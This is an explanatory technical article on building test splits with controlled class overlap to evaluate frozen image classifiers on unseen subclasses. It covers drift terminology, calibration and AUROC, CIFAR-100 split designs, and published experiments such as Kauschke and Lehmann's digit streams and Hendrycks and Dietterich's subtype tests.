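# Evaluating image classifiers when unseen classes arrive after training: test splits with controlled class overlap

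## What changes when a new class arrives, and is it concept drift?

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labeled pictures, then usually freeze it and deploy it. Sooner or later, it receives pictures of a class that was missing from the training set. Researchers study this situation by training a classifier on some classes and testing it on both those classes and new ones. People who work on data streams, distribution shift, failure detection and continual learning have all built such tests, but under different names and with different rules, and there is no standard benchmark.

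*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy example, not a measurement. A classifier labels images "vehicle" or "animal". Its training images of vehicles are all airplanes and automobiles, and those of animals are all birds and cats. It then receives a ship and a deer, and labels both "vehicle" with equally high confidence. The label is right for the ship and wrong for the deer, but the operator can't tell which is which from the output.

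"Vehicle" and "animal" are superclasses, while airplane, ship, cat and deer are subclasses (Su and colleagues write "supertype" and "subtype"). Training classes are those with images in the training data, and later classes are those in the data that arrives afterwards. Class overlap is the share of later classes that are also training classes, and a test designer can set it anywhere from 0 to 1. Ship and deer are unseen subclasses because the training data has no images of them, but the label list still contains a correct answer for each, "vehicle" for ship and "animal" for deer.

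Some new classes fit none of the existing labels. The classifier has a closed label set, so it splits a total probability of 1 between "vehicle" and "animal" even when the photograph shows a chair. Neither label is correct and the classifier should reject the image, which makes the chair an unknown class. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) uses the term "concept stationarity" for the assumption that the designer fixes the number of labels at the start and it never changes. Its example is a street camera that sorts images into bicycle and no bicycle. Whether a class is unknown depends on the label list as much as on the object, so a chair is not an unknown class for that camera, because "no bicycle" is a correct answer.

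The usual way of testing a classifier, on a random split of one labelled collection, cannot show how it handles an unseen subclass. The classifier has not trained on the test images, but it has trained on other images of the same classes. If the collection has 600 ship photographs and a random sixth of all images goes into the test set, about 500 ships go into training, and the chance that all 600 land in the test set is practically zero. If the collection has no ships, the test set has none either. In both cases, the score doesn't measure how the classifier handles ships as an unseen subclass. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) repeats a related criticism, that a random split can hide concept drift because it mixes old data with new. Splitting by class, or by date for drift, avoids these problems.

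### Drift, written as probabilities

The vocabulary for such changes comes from work on data streams, where examples arrive one after another. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, traces the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger in 1986. Let X be an image and Y its correct label. Four distributions matter:

- P(X): how often each kind of image turns up.
- P(Y): how often each label is the correct one.
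- P(X|Y): what the images that belong to a given label look like.
- P(Y|X): how probable each label is, given the image. This is what a classifier tries to estimate.

Bayes' rule relates the distributions of images X and labels Y: P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y) / P(X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a "concept" as the joint distribution of images and labels, so concept drift has occurred between times t and u whenever $P_t(X,Y) \neq P_u(X,Y)$. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) still uses this definition. It is so broad that if the same camera gets more cats this month than last month, the change counts as concept drift.

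Most authors distinguish two kinds of concept drift. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct label for a given image changes. Virtual drift is a change in P(X) without a change in P(Y|X), meaning that different images arrive but the labelling rule stays the same. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) illustrate the difference with a man who reads property news while looking for an apartment. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to him and articles on holiday homes are not. If the news portal gets a new editor, the writing style changes but the same articles stay relevant. If a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses, P(Y) changes. If he buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being relevant. Only this last change makes the old classifier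 wrong about articles it used to classify correctly. The equivalent for images would be an operator's decision that bicycles no longer count as vehicles.

Detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, according to the 2026 framework, because the images need not look any different. Virtual drift changes the images themselves, so in principle it can be detected without labels.

Unfortunately, researchers use these terms inconsistently. Gama and colleagues collected several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift" from earlier papers. In one, it does not affect the target concept, while in another it is a change in the data that moves the decision boundary. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) adds that some writers call virtual drift "data drift" and use "concept drift" only for real drift. The term "concept drift" in a paper's title therefore doesn't show which of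 these the paper studies.

New classes have a separate term in the data-stream literature, concept evolution. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, define it next to drift. Drift is a change in the underlying distribution from one chunk of data to the next. Evolution is growth in the set of labels: if $L_{off}$ is the set of labels available in the training phase, then the later set is

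$$L_{on} = L_{off} \cup \{new_1, \ldots, new_k\}.$$

The formula refers to labels, not objects, so whether a ship is a new class depends on the labelling. If the classifier uses subclass labels (airplane, automobile, bird, cat), the ship adds a fifth label, which is concept evolution. If it uses the two superclass labels, the label set stays the same because the ship is already covered by the vehicle label.

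Drift also comes at different speeds. In sudden drift, the distribution changes at once, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration (an example from Gama et al.). In gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a while as the new one becomes more common. Incremental drift passes through many small intermediate steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. For the vehicle and animal classifier, drift is sudden if someone moves the camera to a harbour and ships start appearing immediately, and recurring if deer come down to the road every autumn.

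Authors have argued over whether gradual and incremental drift are really different. Webb and colleagues settle part of this with a formula. Let f be the probability that the new concept is in force, rising from 0 to 1 during the transition. The data at any moment then follow the mixture

$$P = (1-f)\,P_{old} + f\,P_{new}.$$

They call this probabilistic drift and show that it may be incremental but does not have to be. A test set that combines training classes with new ones can be read as a snapshot of such a stream at one value of f. A design that trains on one set of classes and tests only on new ones has no transition, so it measures the response to a sudden change.

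### An unseen subclass, an unknown class and a changed appearance

The table compares three things that can happen to the vehicle and animal classifier. It assumes that P(Y) is measured over superclass labels, with one extra label for things that are neither vehicles nor animals.

| Case | Example | Correct label | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen subclass | a ship | vehicle | changes | can stay the same | changes for "vehicle" | usually stays the same |
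| Unknown class | a chair | none on the list | changes | changes, since a new label now occurs | stays the same for the old labels | usually stays the same |
| Known class, changed appearance | an automobile in heavy rain | vehicle | changes | can stay the same | changes for "vehicle" | usually stays the same |

Under the strict definition, none of the three is normally real drift. A ship was a vehicle before the classifier received one, and the arrival of ships does not change the correct label of any image. The problem was an incomplete sample. This is close to the oldest meaning of virtual drift that Gama and colleagues list, which attributes drift to incomplete data rather than a change in the world.

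A new kind of vehicle can change P(Y|X) for ambiguous images, even if nobody redefines "vehicle". Suppose that a small grey shape against a blue background appears in 2 of every 1,000 vehicle images in training (distant airplanes) and 8 of every 1,000 animal images (distant birds), and that the two labels are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the chance that such an image shows a vehicle is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. If ships then join the stream and raise the vehicle figure to 8 in 1,000, the chance becomes 8/(8 + 8) = 0.5. This ambiguity hardly arises for a sharp photograph of a ship. Because P(Y|X) depends on P(X|Y) in this way, Žliobaitė argues that the distinction between real and virtual drift is not essential in practice, and she drops it. That seems reasonable for her setting, where the true label arrives after each prediction and the learner updates either way. The distinction matters more for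 a frozen classifier, because it separates a model that has gone out of date from one whose training set lacked some kinds of image.

Still, each of the three cases is called concept drift somewhere. The changed appearance is the least controversial. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, class it as "data drift", along with studies that add simulated weather to MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Lesort and colleagues would call it "domain drift", meaning new data for the same labels. But most surveys count virtual drift as a kind of concept drift, and Gama and colleagues say in a footnote that calling one kind "real" does not mean the others are not concept drift.

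Almost every author classifies the arrival of the chair class differently. Webb and colleagues treat "novel class appearance" as a special case of concept drift, in which the probability of a label goes from zero to something positive. Lesort and colleagues call it "virtual concept drift". Oliveira and colleagues call it concept evolution, which they treat as separate from drift, and Gama and colleagues leave novelty detection out of their survey. An example from Webb and colleagues also shows that a new class can involve real drift. A business predicts which option a user will click on a web page, and then the page gets a new option. The users are the same, but the right prediction for some of them has changed. An image of a chair, by contrast, never had a different correct label.

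The best precedent for the unseen subclass is what Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift. When somebody invents a new form of fraud, for example, the probability of the class "fraud" changes for the transactions related to it, while older frauds go on as before. Like ships arriving under the label "vehicle", the new fraud is a new subclass of a known superclass. But a pattern of payments that was innocent last year can be a sign of fraud this year, so the correct label for the same record has changed. Because this is a change in P(Y|X), Webb and colleagues classify the case as real drift. When ships arrive, no image that was correctly labelled "animal" becomes a vehicle, so using the term "subconcept drift" for photographs would imply a change in P(Y|X) that hasn't happened for most of them.

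The first and last rows of the table have the same entries, so the four probabilities do not separate a ship from an automobile in the rain. Both are new images under an old label, and Lesort and colleagues' "domain drift" covers both. They differ at the level of subclasses, because the ship changes the mix of subclasses and rain does not. Subclass shift means that the subclasses making up each superclass change while the superclass labels stay the same. Su and colleagues, who call this "subtype shift" and not concept drift, note that it fits neither of the usual headings, because the label stays valid as it does under rain, but the change is in what the image shows rather than how clearly it shows it. They also found that classifiers respond differently to the two kinds of change, which is the best reason for keeping the terms separate.

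### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is 50% for the ship and the deer, but it doesn't account for the classifier's confidence, which was the worrying part.

Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts. If the output for an image is 0.9 for "vehicle" and 0.1 for "animal", the prediction is "vehicle" and the confidence is 0.9. With two labels, confidence is always at least 0.5, however unusual the image is.

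Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the predictions that come with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

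$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose six of ten predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and three of those six are correct, so the gap is |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.45. The other four have an average confidence of 0.65, and three of them are correct, so the gap is |0.75 − 0.65| = 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31, or 31 percentage points. ECE doesn't show that the first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident, because it uses absolute gaps, so it is best read alongside accuracy and average confidence.

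The estimate is also biased, and the bias grows as the number of predictions per bin falls. Su and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, and on their largest dataset 80% of the predictions for training classes fell in the top bin. They therefore repeated every comparison with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, and again with two scores that need no bins. One is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability on the correct label. The other is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. The comparisons came out the same way, so at least in their study the choice of bins did not produce the result.

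AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is about order and not about values. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. What counts as "positive" is up to the person who runs the test, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Take four images:

| Image | Status | Prediction | Confidence |
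|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | training class | vehicle (correct) | 0.90 |
| deer | unseen subclass | vehicle (wrong) | 0.80 |
| ship | unseen subclass | vehicle (correct) | 0.60 |
| cat | training class | vehicle (wrong) | 0.55 |

Failure detection aims to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, so the positive cases are the automobile and the ship. There are four pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Confidence is higher for the correct one in three of them (the exception is ship against deer), which gives an AUROC of 0.75. If the aim is instead to detect unseen subclasses by their low confidence, the positive cases are the ship and the deer. Both have lower confidence than the automobile but higher confidence than the cat, so two of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5. For these four images, confidence is therefore somewhat useful for finding errors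 but no better than chance for finding unseen subclasses. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which asks whether an image comes from outside the training distribution, also uses AUROC to measure how well a score picks out unseen cases.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so shrinking them all by a rule that preserves that order leaves AUROC unchanged, though it can change ECE a lot. A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its errors well, or be well calibrated and rank them badly. Rescaling the confidences this way can fix bad calibration but not bad ranking.

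### The make-up of CIFAR-100

Many of these tests use CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs that Krizhevsky published in 2009. It has 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of 5 classes each. The superclass "fish", for instance, contains sharks and trout. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. Because the standard split includes every class in both the training and test sets, a designer who wants unseen subclasses has to remove them from the training set.

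Su and colleagues removed two of the five classes in each superclass from training, leaving 60 classes with 30,000 training images. The test set has 6,000 images of those classes and 4,000 of the unseen ones. They use the dataset as a low-resolution sanity check and base their main claims on larger datasets. Having only 100 test images per class also limits what the results can show about any single class. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for one class and about 0.8 for all 4,000 unseen-class images.

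## How is a test split with a chosen class overlap built?

The design begins with two lists, the training classes A and the later classes B. As a formula, class overlap is

$$o = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

The vertical bars mean "number of classes in". Suppose a classifier trains on airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats, and later receives automobiles, cats, ships and deer. Two of the four later classes are also training classes, so o = 2/4 = 0.5.

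The divisor is B because the overlap measures how much of the later data comes from classes the classifier knows. Training classes that are missing from the later data don't lower the overlap. If this classifier later receives only cats, the overlap is 1, even though three of its four training classes are absent.

When classes form a hierarchy, the lists also need to be of subclasses, not superclasses. Counting superclasses in this example (vehicles and animals) gives an overlap of 1 and misses the two unseen subclasses.

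### Shared classes but no shared images

A test split can share any proportion of its classes with the training set, but it must not share any images. A classifier can label a cat photograph from its training set correctly from memory, so a correct answer on that photograph doesn't show whether it can recognize other cats.

The standard CIFAR files break this rule. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that about 800 CIFAR-10 test images, 8% of the test set, show the same object in the same pose as a training image. Most classifiers got 99 to 100% of these near-duplicates right.

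In an overlap test, near-duplicates of training images raise only the score for training classes, because the designer has removed all images of the unseen classes from the training set. Suppose that 8% of the test images from training classes are near-duplicates, and the classifier gets all of them right and 80% of the others. Its accuracy on training classes is then 0.08 × 100 + 0.92 × 80 = 81.6%, which makes the gap between training and unseen classes 1.6 points too wide. This error hardly matters when the gap is 40 points, but it does matter when comparing two methods that differ by 2 points.

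*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) presents ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, versions of the CIFAR datasets that replace the duplicates in the test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR came from. Each candidate was inspected by eye next to its three nearest neighbours in the existing training and test sets. The training images are unchanged, so a designer only has to swap the test files.

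The difference between the two kinds of overlap is clearest in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures how similarly pairs of trained models represent the same inputs, not their accuracy on later classes, but its way of building the data is relevant. In one series, the two training sets contain the same classes and share a fraction α of the images in each class. In the other, each set has K classes, and the two sets have αK of them in common. Li and colleagues point out that the second series doesn't isolate the effect of sharing classes, because the sets also share the images in those classes. To avoid this, they train both models on the same artificial pictures, which combine a shape, a digit and a colour, and change only the labels.

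Class overlap is simpler to handle with a train-and-test split because each class has separate training and test images. Cats can be on both class lists without any cat photograph being in both sets.

### Why openness is a different measure

People who work on open-set recognition, where a classifier has to name the classes it knows and reject the rest, have their own number for this. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined the "openness" of a problem as

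$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

where the target classes are those that the classifier has to identify. If the same 10 classes serve all three purposes, openness is 1 − √(20/20) = 0 and the problem is closed. If the test grows to 100 classes, openness is 1 − √(20/110) = 0.57. Without the square root it would be 0.82. Scheirer and colleagues added the root because the value would otherwise move quickly toward 1 with only a moderate number of classes. They left out the number of images per class on the grounds that it affects the accuracy of a given classifier but isn't a property of the problem.

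The formula has a flaw, which Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, show with a small example. Take 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. Openness is then 1 − √(20/18), or about −0.05, which makes no sense for a measure that is supposed to start at 0. Their corrected version drops the target classes:

$$O^{*} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2|A|}{|A| + |B|}}$$

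For the same example it gives 0.11. Geng and colleagues note that most open-set work assumes that every training class also appears in the test. In that case the overlap is simply |A|/|B|, and one measure converts into the other:

$$O^{*} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2o}{1+o}}$$

An overlap of 0.5, for instance, is an openness of 0.18.

Without that assumption, even the corrected formula is no use for this purpose, because it depends only on how many classes there are, not on which ones. With 60 training classes and 40 later classes, it gives 1 − √(120/100), or about −0.10, whether none, 20 or all 40 of the later classes are also training classes. The overlap in these three cases is 0, 0.5 and 1.

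Neither number shows whether a new class is an unseen subclass or an unknown class. For a classifier of vehicles and animals, adding a ship class lowers the overlap by the same amount as adding a chair class, although only the ship has a correct label. The designer therefore has to state separately whether the label list contains a correct answer for each new class.

### Three ways to bring in new classes

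Kauschke and Lehmann (2019), in *Towards Neural Network Patching*, built an early deep-learning set of the basic designs. They wanted to repair a trained network after its data had changed, by attaching a small second network (the "patch"), and for this they needed data that changes at a known moment. They arranged the 70,000 digits of MNIST as a stream and changed the classes partway through:

- In "appear", the stream starts with the digits 0 to 4, and 5 to 9 then join them.
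- In "transfer", 5 to 9 replace 0 to 4 and come with their own labels.
- In "remap", images of 5 to 9 replace those of 0 to 4 but take over the old labels, so the correct answers are still 0 to 4.

They built the same three streams from the digits and capital letters in NIST, a larger collection of handprinted characters. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for networks they trained beforehand and did not update. Each range covers three types of network.

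| Stream | Training classes | Later classes | Correct labels | Class overlap | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST appear | 0–4 | 0–9 | their own | 0.50 | 50.6–50.9% |
| MNIST transfer | 0–4 | 5–9 | their own | 0 | 0% |
| MNIST remap | 0–4 | 5–9 | 0–4 | 0 | 33.6–42.0% |
| NIST appear | A–Z | A–Z and 0–9 | their own | 0.72 | 64.9–69.9% |
| NIST transfer | 0–9 | A–Z | their own | 0 | 0% |
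| NIST remap | 0–9 | A–J | 0–9 | 0 | 13.1–13.6% |

"Appear" tests what happens when new classes arrive and the old ones stay. The frozen network was trained without the new digits, 5 to 9, so it gets all images of them wrong. Its accuracy of about 51% is therefore roughly the share of old digits in the stream. On NIST, 26 of the 36 later classes are old, which limits its accuracy to about 72%.

The "Transfer" split contains none of the old classes, so the frozen network always scores zero on it, however well it was trained. The split becomes informative only when the network may learn from the new images, because it then has no old classes to preserve and any head start must come from what it learned on other classes.

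"Remap" keeps the label list fixed while every image changes. A ship that arrives under the label "vehicle" also gets an existing label, but it really is a vehicle, whereas a 7 counts as a 2 only because the experimenters decided so. The frozen MNIST networks still beat the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. If the digits are paired in order, a 9 counts as a 4 and an 8 as a 3, and these pairs look alike in handwriting, which would explain at least some of the surplus. On NIST the networks reached 13%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. This kind of test measures accidental resemblance more than knowledge of a category, and getting valid labels for new images requires a class hierarchy.

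Remap and transfer are most useful as a pair, since their images are identical and only the labels differ. Kauschke and Lehmann kept the early layers of one network fixed and retrained the rest after the change, starting either from the old weights (the numbers a network learns) or from random ones. With a fully connected network on MNIST, the old weights gave higher average accuracy in remap (88.5% against 86.9%), but random weights did better in transfer (77.5% against 71.2%). This reversal must come from the labels. It did not occur with a convolutional network, where random weights did better in remap as well.

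The same authors made streams that kept all ten digits but changed their appearance. When they flipped the images both vertically and horizontally, the frozen networks got only 30 to 40% of them right, even though the class overlap was 1. High overlap therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy, and a designer who wants to study new classes has to keep image quality and orientation the same.

Researchers still use the replacement design for other purposes. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) uses a stream of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images in which beavers replace bears at image 400. The task is to locate the change from a classifier's outputs. When the classifier had trained for 5 epochs (passes through the training data), the method could only place the change between images 387 and 434. After another 20 epochs, the method narrowed this to images 398 to 405 and three single positions soon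 after. The classes were the same both times, so the difference comes from the classifier. Two studies with identical class lists can therefore disagree just because their classifiers differ.

### A CIFAR-100 split, step by step

CIFAR-100 makes it easy to build three later sets that differ in class overlap but not in size or labels, because every superclass has the same number of subclasses and every subclass has the same number of images.

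1. In each superclass, pick three of the five subclasses at random for training. For fish, these might be aquarium fish, flatfish and ray, which leaves shark and trout unseen.
2. Collect the training images of the chosen subclasses. There are 60 × 500 = 30,000. Put away the 20,000 training images of the other 40 subclasses.
3. Label each image with its superclass only. A ray is now just "fish", and the classifier has 20 possible answers.
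4. Train the classifier, using a held-back part of the 30,000 images to decide when to stop, and then freeze it.
5. From the official test images, assemble later sets with two subclasses per superclass. Both, one or neither of the two should be training classes.

| Class overlap | Example: the fish in the set | Training classes | Unseen subclasses | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shark, trout | 0 | 40 | 4,000 |
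| 0.5 | ray, shark | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 1 | flatfish, ray | 40 | 0 | 4,000 |

Each set has 200 images for each of the 20 labels, so the label frequencies, P(Y), are the same in all three sets. All three test the same frozen classifier. Su and colleagues divide the classes in the same way but score the two groups separately instead of mixing them. BREEDS, a group of benchmarks made from the ImageNet photograph collection, also divides the subclasses within each superclass.

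### Why the two accuracies belong apart

Suppose the later set has N images and all its classes are the same size. Then oN images come from training classes and (1 − o)N from unseen ones. Let $a_{seen}$ be the classifier's accuracy on training classes and $a_{unseen}$ its accuracy on unseen subclasses. The number of correct predictions is

$$oN \times a_{seen} + (1-o)N \times a_{unseen}$$

and dividing by N gives the accuracy on the whole set:

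$$\text{accuracy}(o) = o \times a_{seen} + (1-o) \times a_{unseen}$$

If a classifier's accuracy were 90% on training classes and 50% on unseen subclasses, its overall accuracy would be 50% at an overlap of 0, 70% at 0.5 and 90% at 1.

The arithmetic puts these three points on a straight line for any frozen model, so the line isn't a finding about this particular classifier. Anyone who knows the two end points can calculate the values between them. The formula assumes that the model's answer to one image doesn't depend on the others in the set, so it fails for a system that adapts to the images as it classifies them. Real measurements will also scatter around the line, because the set at 0.5 contains different subclasses from the sets at 0 and 1, and some subclasses are harder than others.

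Kauschke and Lehmann have real data that follow the formula closely. They repeated MNIST "appear" with different starting digits, from just 0 and 1 up to 0 through 8, always with all ten digits after the change. The unseen accuracy is zero in these streams, so the formula shrinks to o × $a_{seen}$. These are the results for a frozen convolutional network:

| Training digits | Class overlap | Accuracy after the change |
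|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.2 | 22.5% |
| 0–2 | 0.3 | 33.2% |
| 0–3 | 0.4 | 41.1% |
| 0–4 | 0.5 | 50.8% |
| 0–5 | 0.6 | 60.3% |
| 0–6 | 0.7 | 70.2% |
| 0–7 | 0.8 | 79.3% |
| 0–8 | 0.9 | 88.8% |

The NIST version shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 21.6% when 8 of the 36 later classes were in training and 90.3% when 34 were. The accuracy in the first row of the table is slightly higher than equal class sizes would allow. A network that knows only two of ten equally common digits can get at most 20% right, so zeros and ones must have made up more than a fifth of that stream. When class sizes differ, o in the formula has to be the share of images, not of classes.

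Combined accuracy alone doesn't show how well a classifier handles unseen subclasses. A result of 70% at an overlap of 0.5 could come from 90% on training classes and 50% on unseen subclasses, or from 70% on both, in which case the classifier is no less accurate on unseen subclasses. The choice of overlap can also change which of two classifiers looks better, even when either value would be reasonable. If one classifier scores 95% on training classes and 40% on unseen subclasses, and another scores 80% and 60%, the second scores higher overall at an overlap of 0.5, by 70% to 67.5%, but the first scores higher at 0.75, by 81.25% to 75%.

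It is even more important to report calibration separately, because expected calibration error does not average in this way. Suppose a classifier makes a group of predictions with a confidence of 0.80, half on training classes and half on unseen subclasses. If 90% of the first half and 70% of the second half are correct, each half has a calibration gap of 0.10. Together they are 80% correct, so the combined gap is zero even though the classifier is underconfident on the training classes and overconfident on the unseen subclasses.

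The pooled AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones also isn't, in general, a weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, and it can lie outside their range. This is because pooling adds pairs that neither group contains by itself, such as a correct prediction for a ray and a wrong one for a shark.

For a frozen classifier, it is enough to report two accuracies, one on seen classes and one on new classes. Mixed sets are still worth building for methods that look at many images at once, such as drift detectors or classifiers that keep learning, because the proportion of new classes can affect how these methods behave.

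### Changing the later set or the training set

One way to vary the overlap is to keep the classifier and change the later classes, as in the CIFAR-100 example. The other is to keep the later classes and change the training classes, as in the digit table, where every row therefore has a different network.

The second approach, raising the overlap by adding training classes, changes several things at once. It usually adds training images too. Using all five subclasses of each CIFAR-100 superclass takes 50,000 images, against 30,000 for three. If every class has its own label, the task also gets harder, because telling nine digits apart is more difficult than telling 0 from 1. The general image features that the network learns change as well. Kauschke and Lehmann saw this in their patches, which took their input from an inner layer of the old network and were trained on all ten digits after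 the new digits appeared. The average accuracy of the patch alone was 81.8% when the old network had trained on 0 and 1, and 94.6% when it had trained on 0 to 8. They attribute the difference to the quality of the old network's features.

A test that varied the overlap through the training set would mix the effect of overlap with that of training diversity, even if the number of images stayed fixed. Su and colleagues gave each of 25 broad categories of ImageNet photographs a fixed budget of training images and spread it over one, two, three or four subclasses. Accuracy on unseen subclasses was 26.1%, 35.9%, 44.4% and 45.8%, respectively. The overlap with the unseen test classes was zero every time, so almost 20 points came from the diversity of the training set. These are single runs, and the last step of 1.4 points is too small to conclude much from, but the overall rise is large.

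Changing the later set avoids all this because there is only one classifier, but the later sets then contain different subclasses. If sharks and trout happen to be harder to recognise than flatfish and rays, accuracy will be lower at an overlap of 0 for reasons unrelated to training. Changing the training set doesn't have this problem because the later images stay the same. It is also the right method for questions about the training data, such as how many kinds of fish somebody needs to photograph before the classifier classifies a new one correctly.

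### Rotation, repeated draws and model selection

Rotating the held-out subclasses deals with the difference in difficulty. The five subclasses of each superclass are numbered in random order. The first round holds out subclasses 1 and 2 and trains on the other three. The next four rounds hold out 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1. After five rounds, each subclass has been a training class three times and an unseen class twice. If sharks are difficult whether or not the classifier has trained on them, they lower both the training-class and unseen-class averages, and the comparison is between results on sharks with and without that training. Rotation requires five training runs instead of one.

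Rotation in this fixed order covers only five of the ten possible pairs per superclass. Subclasses 1 and 3, for instance, are never unseen together. The choice of pairs can affect the results, because an unseen shark may be easier to recognise as a fish if the training set includes another fish that resembles it. Repeating the procedure with a new random order brings in other combinations.

Many researchers train the same network several times with different random seeds, which change things like the starting weights, but these runs don't show how much the results depend on which classes were drawn for training. Kauschke and Lehmann averaged the frozen-network results over five such runs and found an average standard deviation of 1.35 points, leaving out the transfer streams. Each stream had the same training digits in all five runs, so this figure doesn't include the effect of choosing other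 digits. Su and colleagues report single runs and checked them with a second seed, again with the same division into training and unseen subclasses. In their ImageNet test, accuracy on unseen subclasses ranged from 5.3% for big cats to 96.0% for dogs. Dogs also had far more training subclasses, so difficulty isn't the only reason for the spread, but it is wide enough that it would be risky to assume another draw would give the same average.

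If five draws give accuracies of 46%, 52%, 49%, 55% and 48% on unseen classes, the mean is 50% and the standard deviation between draws is 3.5 points. The standard error of the mean is then about 3.5/√5 = 1.6 points, twice the 0.8 points obtained by treating 4,000 test images as the only source of uncertainty. The 1.6-point estimate is still rough because the draws share many classes and so aren't fully independent.

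The unseen subclasses also have to be kept out of every decision about the model, including how long to train, how fast to adjust the weights and which saved version to keep. If a designer saves the network after every epoch and keeps the version with the best accuracy on sharks and trout, the designer has used shark images to choose the model even though none were in the training set, so its score on sharks is likely to be too high.

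Su and colleagues prevent this by dividing the data into four groups. The first is for training. The second contains other images of the training classes, which they use to choose a saved version of the model and to adjust its confidence after training. The third contains test images of the training classes, and the fourth contains test images of unseen subclasses. They record the exact split in a file so that others can rebuild it.

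Some methods have settings, such as a threshold for flagging unfamiliar images, that can only be tuned on new subclasses. Tuning them requires a separate group of classes. On CIFAR-100, one could train on three subclasses per superclass, tune on the fourth and test on the fifth. This halves the unseen part of the test to 20 classes and 2,000 images. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from sampling images alone rises from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points.

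The rule also applies to pretraining. Su and colleagues start from random weights for their main results, because a network pretrained on a large photograph collection may have learned from pictures of the held-out subclasses.

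## What do class hierarchies add to the test?

A class hierarchy makes it possible to score a classifier on unseen subclasses. If the labels are aquarium fish, flatfish and ray, the classifier gets every shark wrong because "shark" is not one of its options. With superclass labels, the right answer for a shark is "fish", and accuracy on sharks can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The hierarchy also distinguishes unseen subclasses from unknown classes. A new class is an unseen subclass if it shares its superclass with at least one training class, and an unknown class otherwise.

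A designer can get superclass predictions by training on superclass labels, or by training on subclass labels and adding up the subclass probabilities within each superclass. If a picture gets 0.3 for ray, 0.2 for flatfish and 0.1 for aquarium fish, it gets 0.6 for fish. The two methods may differ in accuracy on sharks, because a network trained to distinguish rays from flatfish learns details that a network trained only on "fish" doesn't need.

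### The subtype experiments

Appendix G of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes an early test of this kind, which measures what the paper calls "subtype robustness". People recognize an unfamiliar species of bird as a bird, and a classifier that has learned what birds have in common should too.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used two versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and is the usual training set for image classifiers, while ImageNet-22K is a much larger collection that contains it. They picked 25 broad types by hand from ImageNet-22K, such as amphibian, big cat, footwear, fungus and vehicle. A subclass of these types counted as seen if it was in ImageNet-1K and as unseen if it was only in ImageNet-22K. They took networks already trained on the 1,000 classes, retrained only the last layer on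 the seen subclasses to predict one of the 25 types, and tested the result on both groups.

The networks were noticeably less accurate on unseen subclasses. Hendrycks and Dietterich plotted this accuracy against each network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and the architectures fell close to a single trend line. So none of the designs available in 2019 was especially good at recognizing new subclasses.

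An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), reports results for two smaller tests. In one, a network was trained to predict CIFAR-100 superclasses with one, two, three or four of the five subclasses in each superclass withheld. Averaged over the four versions, its error rate was 59.7% on images from unseen subclasses and 13.2% on images from training subclasses. Guessing among the 20 superclasses would be wrong 95% of the time, so the network carried over something about each superclass, but far less than its accuracy on training subclasses would suggest.

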